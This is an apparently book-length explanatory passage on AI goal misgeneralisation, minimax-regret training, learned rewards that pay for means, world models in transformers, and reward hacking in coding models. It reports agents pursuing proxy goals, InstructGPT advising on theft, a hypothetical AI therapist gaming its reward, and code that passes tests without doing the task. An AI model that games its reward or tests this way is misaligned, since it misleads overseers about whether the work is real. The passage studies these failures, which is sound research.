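In the other example, an agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it cleared the trees from most of its worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent drove them extinct.

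The best-known example in the paper is an agent that was penalized repeatedly for copying its partner. Its original developers had built it to learn from others, and had also trained it to predict where its partner was. The partner sometimes vanished partway through training episodes, so the agent learned to follow while it could and then remember the route. The developers suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn when to copy.

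Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on sums with unknown quantities, such as *x* + *y* − 3. The prompt contained ten worked dialogues, and in each one the model asked for the values of exactly two unknowns before answering. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it would first ask what 6 was. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but Gopher's behaviour fitted the task of asking at least one question before answering. The researchers did not adjust the network's weights, so the ten examples served as its training.

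They are less sure about InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on people's ratings of how helpful, truthful and harmless its answers were. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If the raters had seen few such questions, the model could have learned to always be informative because that had always earned good ratings. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the fault was in the training signal.

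Most of these examples are weak evidence of how common the failure is, because the researchers built them to go wrong. Shah and colleagues admit this and call for studies that vary many fixed features of training and count how many lead to a wrong goal.

### Goal-directed agents and mere devices

Shah and colleagues can say that Gopher had a goal of asking questions because their definition does not require an inner goal. Under that definition, a system's behaviour fits a goal if the system already performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, so the same behaviour can fit several goals.

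Langosco and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the behaviour really is goal-directed. To test it they borrow a method that Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg published in 2018, which compares two kinds of explanation for what a system did. An "agent" is a system that heads for some goal. A "device" is a fixed table that gives a response to each observation. Let *τ* be the record of what the system did, *R* a possible goal and *d* a possible device. Then

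*p*(agent) = the sum over all *R* of *P*(*τ* | *R*) × *η*(*R*),

*p*(device) = the sum over all *d* of *P*(*τ* | *d*) × *η*(*d*).

Here *η* is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

Purposeful behaviour favours the agent explanation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system crosses a grid of 400 squares by a shortest route of 20 steps, and at each step two of the four possible moves would bring it closer to its final square. If each square is equally likely to be its goal, the agent explanation gives this route a probability of 1/400 × (1/2)²⁰. Suppose instead that the device is a table that lists a move for each square, and all tables are equally likely. The device explanation then gives the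 route a probability of (1/4)²⁰, which is about 2,600 times smaller. If the system had wandered, many of its steps would have led away from any given square, and the agent explanation would have fit the route poorly.

Langosco and colleagues tried the method on routes through a small maze. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the system did | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
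|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Went to the usual place after the goal had moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wandered at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Went to the goal in its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly identifies the wanderer as the only device. But the researchers had scripted these routes, so the result shows only that the definition works on clear cases. They did not apply it to the CoinRun agents, and they concede that the calculation is usually impossible in large environments and that it is hard to say which goals were likely beforehand.

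The answer also depends on which devices are allowed. The devices in this test could detect only what was in the next square, in the direction of the last move. A richer set might include "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way", which describes the CoinRun agent fairly well without mentioning a goal. The agent's behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out that it had a habit rather than a goal.

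### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, went to the corner in many others, and reached neither in a few. So "it goes to the corner" is a poor summary of what this agent had learned.

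A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. A mouse can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps should matter to an agent that plans its route to the cheese. This agent seems to have responded partly to how near the cheese looked.

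Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the 15-layer network, which produces 128 grids of numbers, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 grids, the researchers replaced them with the corresponding grids from a different maze. The agent's most likely move where the paths split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in another place in the different maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

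The researchers also set a single number, at a chosen place on one of the 11 grids, to a high value and left the other 32,767 numbers at that stage unchanged. The agent often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from its usual path to the top right corner. Changing all 11 grids steered the agent slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also hold information about the cheese's location.

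These results partly answer the sceptic's objection. The network has an adjustable internal marker for where to go and machinery that finds a way there, which a fixed habit of moving up and right would not involve. In that limited sense, the network did represent a goal. But its attraction to cheese that merely looks close is more like a reflex, and nobody has found a single place in the network where its goal is stored.

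The results also show that this agent had learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and weighed them differently from maze to maze, so "it learned the wrong goal" is too simple a description. Like the image classifiers that recognised birds but relied on the background, it had learned much of what the task required. It may have been a special case, because its cheese had appeared in different places within the block during training. In CoinRun, where the coin never moved, the agent's value estimate did not depend on the coin.

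### How a rare warning gets lost

If distinguishing cases teach an agent the right goal, a designer needs to know how many are enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this question mathematically. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. Their "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" occurs when the share of distinguishing levels rises from a small *α* in training to a larger *β* in deployment. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent that pursues only the proxy can lose more than *C* on a distinguishing level.

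Ordinary training tries to maximise the average score over the training levels. Because it never fully succeeds, the paper assumes that training may stop at any policy whose average is within some tolerance *ε* of the best. The first theorem is that if *α* is no larger than *ε*, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and scores more than *β* × *C* below the best score there.

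For instance, suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, *C* is 0.8 and every level in deployment is distinguishing. The best policy scores 1 everywhere. A policy that follows the proxy also scores 1 on 99% of the training levels but, say, 0.15 on the rest. Its average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.9915.

That is 0.0085 below the best, well within the tolerance, but the same policy scores 0.15 in deployment. Even if it had scored zero on the distinguishing levels, its training average would have been 0.99 and it would still have passed. With these numbers, the policy would fall outside the tolerance only if distinguishing levels made up more than about 2.4% of training.

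The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but whether training will find it depends on inductive bias. If cheese is easier for an agent to learn than corners, the agent may well learn the right goal even if the cheese is always in the corner.

### Training against an adversary

One remedy is to change which levels the agent practises on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a method called minimax regret. *Regret* is the difference between the best score any policy could get on a level and the agent's score. A second program, the adversary, chooses levels that make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent learns to keep its worst regret small.

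In the example, the adversary would respond to the proxy-following policy by choosing only distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is 0.85. A policy that pursues the true goal has no regret on any level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.02 of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. This is the second theorem. *α* does not appear in it because the adversary can choose any proportion of distinguishing levels, however rare they were to begin with.

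An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing impossible levels, such as mazes where the cheese is walled off. Every policy scores zero on these mazes, so regret is zero too. An adversary that instead looked for low scores could choose only these mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The adversary must be able to choose the situations that arise in deployment, and the designers must be able to train the agent in them, usually in a simulator. The reward must also be right in those unusual situations, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake. The adversary has to find levels with nearly the highest regret, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. The agent must also be able to see which level it is in. If part of the level is hidden, even the best policy may have some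 regret, and the guarantee has to allow for that. The designers do not need to know what the proxy is, a considerable advantage over methods that need examples of a known shortcut.

### How well it worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the researchers tested which one the mouse would go to when they were apart. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels during training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested every agent only on distinguishing levels.

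Agents trained in the ordinary way, on a random sample of levels, needed about 10% of those levels to distinguish the right goal from the proxy before they learned the right goal in the corner game and in keys and chests. In the dish game they needed about 1%. With fewer, they still did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy on the distinguishing ones. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Much longer training helped slightly in the dish game.

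The researchers tried two kinds of adversary. One samples levels from the usual training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further practice. The other does the same but also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. In these experiments, the changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could create more distinguishing levels from those already found.

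Both kinds usually showed the agent far more distinguishing levels than ordinary training did. In the corner game, every adversarial method succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer, while ordinary training needed 10%. The improvement was a matter of degree. In a maze where the researchers put the cheese in 122 places, agents with better training found it in more of them.

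The main difficulty is estimating regret, because the best possible score is usually unknown. One estimate subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from the highest score it has ever achieved there. The other uses the true best score, which the researchers could calculate for these small mazes but designers would seldom have in practice. With the true best score, agents trained with the adversary that edits levels learned the right goal in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

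With the realistic estimate, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high score there by luck. If the agent has never done well on a level, its poor score looks nearly optimal and the estimated regret is low. The adversary therefore skips the distinguishing levels, which are the ones the agent needs.

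The weaker adversary also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, since it can only repeat levels that have already come up. If there were no distinguishing levels at all, the level-editing adversary could succeed only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The designers then have to allow the right kind of change, though they need not know in advance which change will matter.

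### When the reward pays for a means

Minimax regret can't help if the reward itself is wrong, because the adversary uses that reward to calculate regret. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a fault of this kind that closely resembles the hoarding of keys. The agent in the key game came to pursue keys even though it was rewarded only for chests, whereas in the cases they consider, the reward function itself rewards the means, as if the game had given rewards for keys.

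This can easily happen when designers learn a reward from people's choices. Researchers often show people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. People naturally prefer the clip that leaves the agent in a more promising position, even if the agent has achieved nothing yet. But the usual method assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip, so it attributes their preference to the position itself. The learned reward therefore includes the position's *value*, the reward that a person expects to follow from it, as though that value were good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare enough single steps in this way, the learned reward ranks positions purely by their value.

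They use an example with three positions to show how much harm this can do. In the first position the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds only occasionally. The second position is useful only as a means of reaching the third, which is the goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step it spends in the second position, and it can stay there as long as it likes or go straight to the third. There it receives a large reward and then returns to the beginning.

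Suppose the end gives a reward of 20 and the agent waits 100 steps on average in the first position. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Now suppose the learned reward is 90% true reward and 10% value. The means has a high value because the end is one step away, so its learned reward is about +0.96 instead of −1. A full round now earns about 0.21 per step by the learned reward, while staying at the means earns 0.96, so the agent will stay there for good. By the true reward it loses a point at every step, and no policy could do worse. In this example, the agent gets stuck this way whenever value makes up more than about 6% of the learned reward.

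The example is so sensitive to small errors in the reward because the agent can reach the end only rarely but can stay at the means indefinitely with little effort. When an agent can repeat the end as easily as the means, such errors matter much less. The proof covers only this three-position case, and Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

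A similar failure occurred in a real game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. In work published in 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it using a reward learned from human preferences. To finish the level, the character has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, which it could do repeatedly, while it could finish the level only once. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

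Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, and later for longer. A reward learned from session transcripts would probably favour getting a patient to resist for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so a system that maximised this reward might keep arranging one-minute successes and never attempt anything harder. A provider would presumably notice and correct that fault, but the same reward could favour other intermediate steps.

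More varied training levels would probably have helped the agent that hoarded keys, because its reward was correct and hoarding would have earned it less. They would not have got the other agent off the ladder if its learned reward still favoured the top rung. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how designers can reward progress without changing which policy is best. Their method works for bonuses that designers deliberately add to a known reward. When a reward is learned from people's choices, designers must first work out which choices were about means and which were about ends.

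## Transformers that predict orbits without learning gravity

The agent that hoarded keys moved through its mazes skilfully but pursued the wrong goal. A system that only makes predictions may instead predict accurately without having learned the rules that govern what it predicts, and nobody may notice until someone uses it for another task.

Astronomy offers an example of the difference. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict planetary positions very well. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that pulls each planet towards the sun. His law also explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

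### Accurate orbits and a meaningless law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained on Kepler's task would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets orbiting a star under Newtonian gravity, and ignored the planets' slight pull on one another. They recorded 1,000 positions per system, weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became two *tokens*, the separate units that such a network reads and writes, for a total of 20 billion tokens.

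The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in this data. The model had 109 million adjustable numbers. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions on solar systems it had not seen. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it was.

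Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *G* × *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network already relied on this force to predict positions, it should need few examples to learn to output it. The researchers therefore *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they continued its training briefly on a new task. They used the orbits of the planets in our own solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network's forces at the other points were poor.

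To find out what law the network might be following, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions. They call each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
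| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

None of the five formulas contains both masses, and three omit the distance. The researchers also tested the search program on force estimates from a simple method. This method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law from these estimates in all five samples, so it was not the cause of the wrong formulas.

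The formulas are good evidence that the network was not using Newton's law, but weak evidence of what it used instead. They do not show that it had learned five different laws of gravity, because the galaxies were random samples from one test set, and a program that has to return some formula will return different ones if the predictions are bad enough.

The comparison with the simple method is also a little unfair to the network. The simple method received the masses directly, but the network had to infer them from coordinates, which hardly reveal a planet's mass because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying the true force at two points in every test system, which a network could in principle use to work out the effect of the masses. They separately trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements depend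 on both masses. The formula this time was *m*₁ / e^*r*, which at least makes the force weaken with distance but is still wrong.

The researchers also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the instructions did not mention that the numbers were forces, so a model that could state Newton's law might still have failed to recognise that it applied.

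### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail at forces for some reason peculiar to that task. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a trained network extrapolates from a few examples. It has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model. It assigns every input to a state, and inputs in the same state are interchangeable.
2. Invent a task that is consistent with this world model, for instance by tossing a coin to label each state 0 or 1.
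3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on a small set of examples of the task.
4. Record the network's outputs for inputs that were not among the examples.
5. Repeat this with many invented tasks, and compare the outputs for pairs of inputs.

If the network extrapolates according to the candidate world model, it should treat equal states alike and different states differently. One measure covers each requirement:

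R-IB = P(same output | same state),

D-IB = 1 − P(same output | different states).

IB stands for inductive bias, R for respecting states and D for distinguishing them.

One of the researchers' tests used a marker on a line of five numbered positions. The marker starts at position 1, and each move takes it left, takes it right or leaves it in place. Consider four inputs:

- A: right
- B: right, stay
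- C: right, right
- D: right, right, stay

A and B end at position 2, while C and D end at position 3. There are four ways to label these two positions with 0 or 1. The table gives the outputs of three imaginary networks for A, B, C and D, in that order.

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Network that tracks position | Network that tracks the last move | Network that tracks legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
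| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| **R-IB** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **D-IB** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The network that tracks the last move groups A with C and B with D, so it often gives different outputs for the same position. The network that tracks legal moves cannot distinguish position 2 from position 3, because the marker can move either way from both. It still has a perfect R-IB, so the probe also needs D-IB. Even the ideal network has a D-IB of 0.5, because the coin gives two different positions the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

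A planetary system has too many possible states to list, so the researchers invented numerical tasks for the orbit network. The correct output for each task was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned the network on 100 tasks with 100 examples each. An ideal learner with access to the true state would give similar outputs for similar states. The orbit network often gave similar outputs for very different states, and different outputs for very similar states.

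### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games, each written only as a list of the squares played. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time.

In the probe, with the board as the state, the transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike (R-IB) and 0.62 for telling different boards apart (D-IB). A transformer not trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. Training on games improved R-IB for the other four types of network, but it lowered D-IB for all five.

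To explain this, the researchers compared pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves with pairs that do not. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first kind of pair and 0.63 for the second, and every other network also scored lower on the first. A network that has to name a legal move can give the same answer for two boards that allow the same moves, since the difference between them matters only later in the game. The transformer only partly grouped boards by their legal moves, though, because a network that tracked nothing else would have scored close to zero on the first kind of pair.

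The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. The network often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real board.

Training on games can help a network even when its probe score is low. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer that had trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not, even though the one without game training had better probe scores. Among the networks that had trained on games, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks. The probe measures how a network extrapolates from about 100 examples, which is only part of what it has learned.

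### Correct directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar gap in transformers that give directions. They used the start and end points of New York taxi rides and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections to generate routes, each written as a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, a second on routes that would be shortest if some streets were longer or shorter, and a third on random walks through the streets.

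By the usual tests, all three networks had learned the map. They gave valid directions for 96 to 99% of new journeys, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A simple classifier could also identify the current intersection from each network's internal activity in more than 90% of cases.

The researchers next checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. They also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, using an algorithm that assumed real streets wherever it could. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors cannot explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes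 with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

They use a variant of Connect Four to explain how a network can pass the usual tests without such knowledge. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Two boards may have the same legal next moves and differ only in which moves are legal hundreds of moves later, so no test of the next move can distinguish them.

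The fault appeared in practice when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the whole route was still valid.

| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
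| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Shortest routes include no wrong turns to recover from, so the network trained on them had little practice in situations where a good map matters, while the network trained on random walks had plenty. The random-walk network also trained on far more routes, 91 million compared with 2.9 million, but the amount of data cannot fully explain why it handled detours better. The network trained on altered street lengths was just as large and had 31 million routes, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route network.

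Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games continued almost perfectly after the researchers changed some of its moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players avoid most of the positions the rules allow, so their games contain less information about the rules.

However, varied training did not produce a correct map of Manhattan, and it has limits in physics too. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested large networks trained on simulations of physical systems. More complex mixtures of training data raised accuracy in the areas they targeted but left large gaps in performance when conditions changed. A network that did well on smooth, gradually fading motion could do badly on waves.

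### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each token, here a bin, by a list of numbers called an embedding, which is random at the start of training. The embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than those of distant bins, and the network has to learn the bins' order from the data.

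Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They tried to predict each bin's true coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, but the best such sum accounted for only about 86% of the variation. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such a poor spatial map. A network could in principle store positions in a more complicated form that this method would miss.

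In small experiments with sine waves, they found that the error in the map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

*R*² is the share of variation the map accounts for, *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The improvement slowed with much more data, so the formula cannot predict how good the map is in the original experiment.

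Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as continuous numbers, but this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues identified a likely reason. A network that predicts many steps ahead builds on its own earlier predictions, so small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data size they tried.

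When the improved network could use up to 100 past positions, it still represented the orbit's ellipse more accurately than Newton's gravitational force. A weighted sum of its internal activity recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.998, compared with only about 0.9 for the force. When the researchers limited the network to the latest two positions, the result reversed, with an *R*² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

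Basic mechanics explains why two positions are enough. If the time between positions, Δ*t*, is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. A network that sees both positions can easily learn the straight line, so it mainly has left to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, Δ*t* was 0.2 and the acceleration at a distance of 1 was 1, so the correction there was 0.04. Two points are also too few to determine an ellipse's shape directly, so the short context made the alternative method much harder to use.

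These results show that the original failure was not inherent in transformers. The same type of network learned to represent either ellipses or forces, depending on how the coordinates were input and how many past positions it could use. The training signal did not favor forces. Networks that could use more past positions represented ellipses and predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

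The researchers, however, relied on a good deal of prior knowledge. They chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two, and they searched the network for forces because they knew that a network that had learned Newton's law would represent them. They acknowledge that their method depends on knowing what to look for; someone studying an unfamiliar system would not know how much of the past to hide from the network.

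They also simplified the problem by giving every star the same mass and every time step the same length. In the original data, the star's mass varied tenfold, so two positions were not enough to determine the next one. A network would need at least a third to judge how strongly the star pulls. Half of the original systems also had six months between positions. The Earth travels halfway round the sun in that time, so a rule for short time steps would be useless.

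The evidence that the short-context network used forces is also indirect. Recovering a quantity from a network's activity shows only that the information is present. Changing the activity would show whether the predictions depend on that information, as it did for the maze agent's record of where the cheese was. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a network learns to predict the next token and also trains on the correct force, energy and angular momentum of each planet. Because the network is given these quantities, it has less of the law to discover for itself.

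### When success requires a world model

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about abilities that require a world model, even if accurate prediction does not. One theorem covers agents that cope with many changes in their surroundings, and the other covers agents that can achieve many goals. Unlike the theorems about proxy goals, these concern what an agent must have learned about the world, whatever its goals.

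Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The world consists of variables that affect one another, such as a treatment, a disease and its symptoms. A shift is an intervention on these variables, for example giving everybody the treatment, or a random mixture of such interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every such shift, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct which variables cause which, and how strongly. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

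The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. In an invented example, a doctor treats every patient on a ward if more than half of them have a disease, and an observer wants to know how common the disease normally is. The observer tells the doctor that someone has deliberately infected a random share of the patients, and varies this share. Suppose the doctor starts treating when it reaches 37.5%. At that point the natural rate *p* must satisfy

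0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5,

so *p* is 20%. If the doctor switches at about 44% on a ward where everybody has had a vaccine, the same calculation gives a natural rate of 10%. The doctor's decisions have revealed that the vaccine halves the disease.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the part of the world that determines its score. A diagnosis fits this assumption, but an action in a video game usually does not.
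- The best decision depends on the state of the world.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Adapting to unknown shifts would be harder, so it would require at least as much knowledge.
- The agent does well after all the shifts in a very large set, which covers interventions on every variable.

The theorem also excludes rare cases in which a variable's effects happen to cancel out. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal structure, and they think the first assumption could be relaxed.

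Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that can act on its world and receives different goals. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as fetching a tool, opening a panel and replacing a part. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance for every such goal. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. Their theorem says that an observer can estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

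√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The method again relies on choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times and can aim for the door to open either at most 70 times or more than 70 times. A competent robot will choose the more likely result. If it chooses "at most 70" over "more than 70", but chooses "more than 60" over "at most 60" when the threshold is 60, the door probably opens on 60 to 70% of pushes.

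If *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of 50% and at most 0.015 for an event with a probability of 1%. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so even a capable agent may have learned nothing about rare events. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, that its rules never change, and that the agent can observe it completely.

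Agents need a world model for goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals on its next move, then even if it chooses perfectly, an observer may be unable to learn anything from its choices about how likely its actions are to lead to each outcome. They also tested their method for recovering a world's rules from an agent's choices, using agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error was still low. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

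The orbit network does not contradict either theorem. It takes no actions and pursues no goals, so the 2025 theorem does not apply to it. The 2024 theorem can apply to prediction, because a forecast does not affect the planets' motion, but it requires the network to predict well after every kind of intervention on a solar system. Vafa and colleagues instead measured its accuracy on new systems drawn from the same ranges as the training data. The network's failure to predict forces correctly does not directly test the theorem either, because asking for forces changes the task rather than the solar system.

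The disagreement is also partly about what "world model" means. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is anything that gives accurate probabilities for the next state, and a network that predicts planetary positions almost perfectly comes close to that. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to use the same underlying state when it learns a new task. Kepler's ellipses would meet the first standard for undisturbed planets but fail the second.

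If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using many from before the collision. A network that computes the force from the last two positions could predict correctly again after two new ones. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on forces would work better in unfamiliar conditions.

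## Language models trained on rewards that can be cheated

The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly without learning the force that produces them. Language models that write software can succeed in a similar way. Much of their training signal comes from automatic checks, and a program can pass a check without doing what it is supposed to do.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

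Developers first train a language model to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about code and how people behave, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. In a typical coding exercise, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a test program runs each one, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed. Passing the tests is a proxy for the target, working software. The tests try only a few inputs, so a solution that recognises those inputs and returns the expected answers will pass every test but be useless for anything else. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns its reward without doing the intended task, as the boat that circled for points did.

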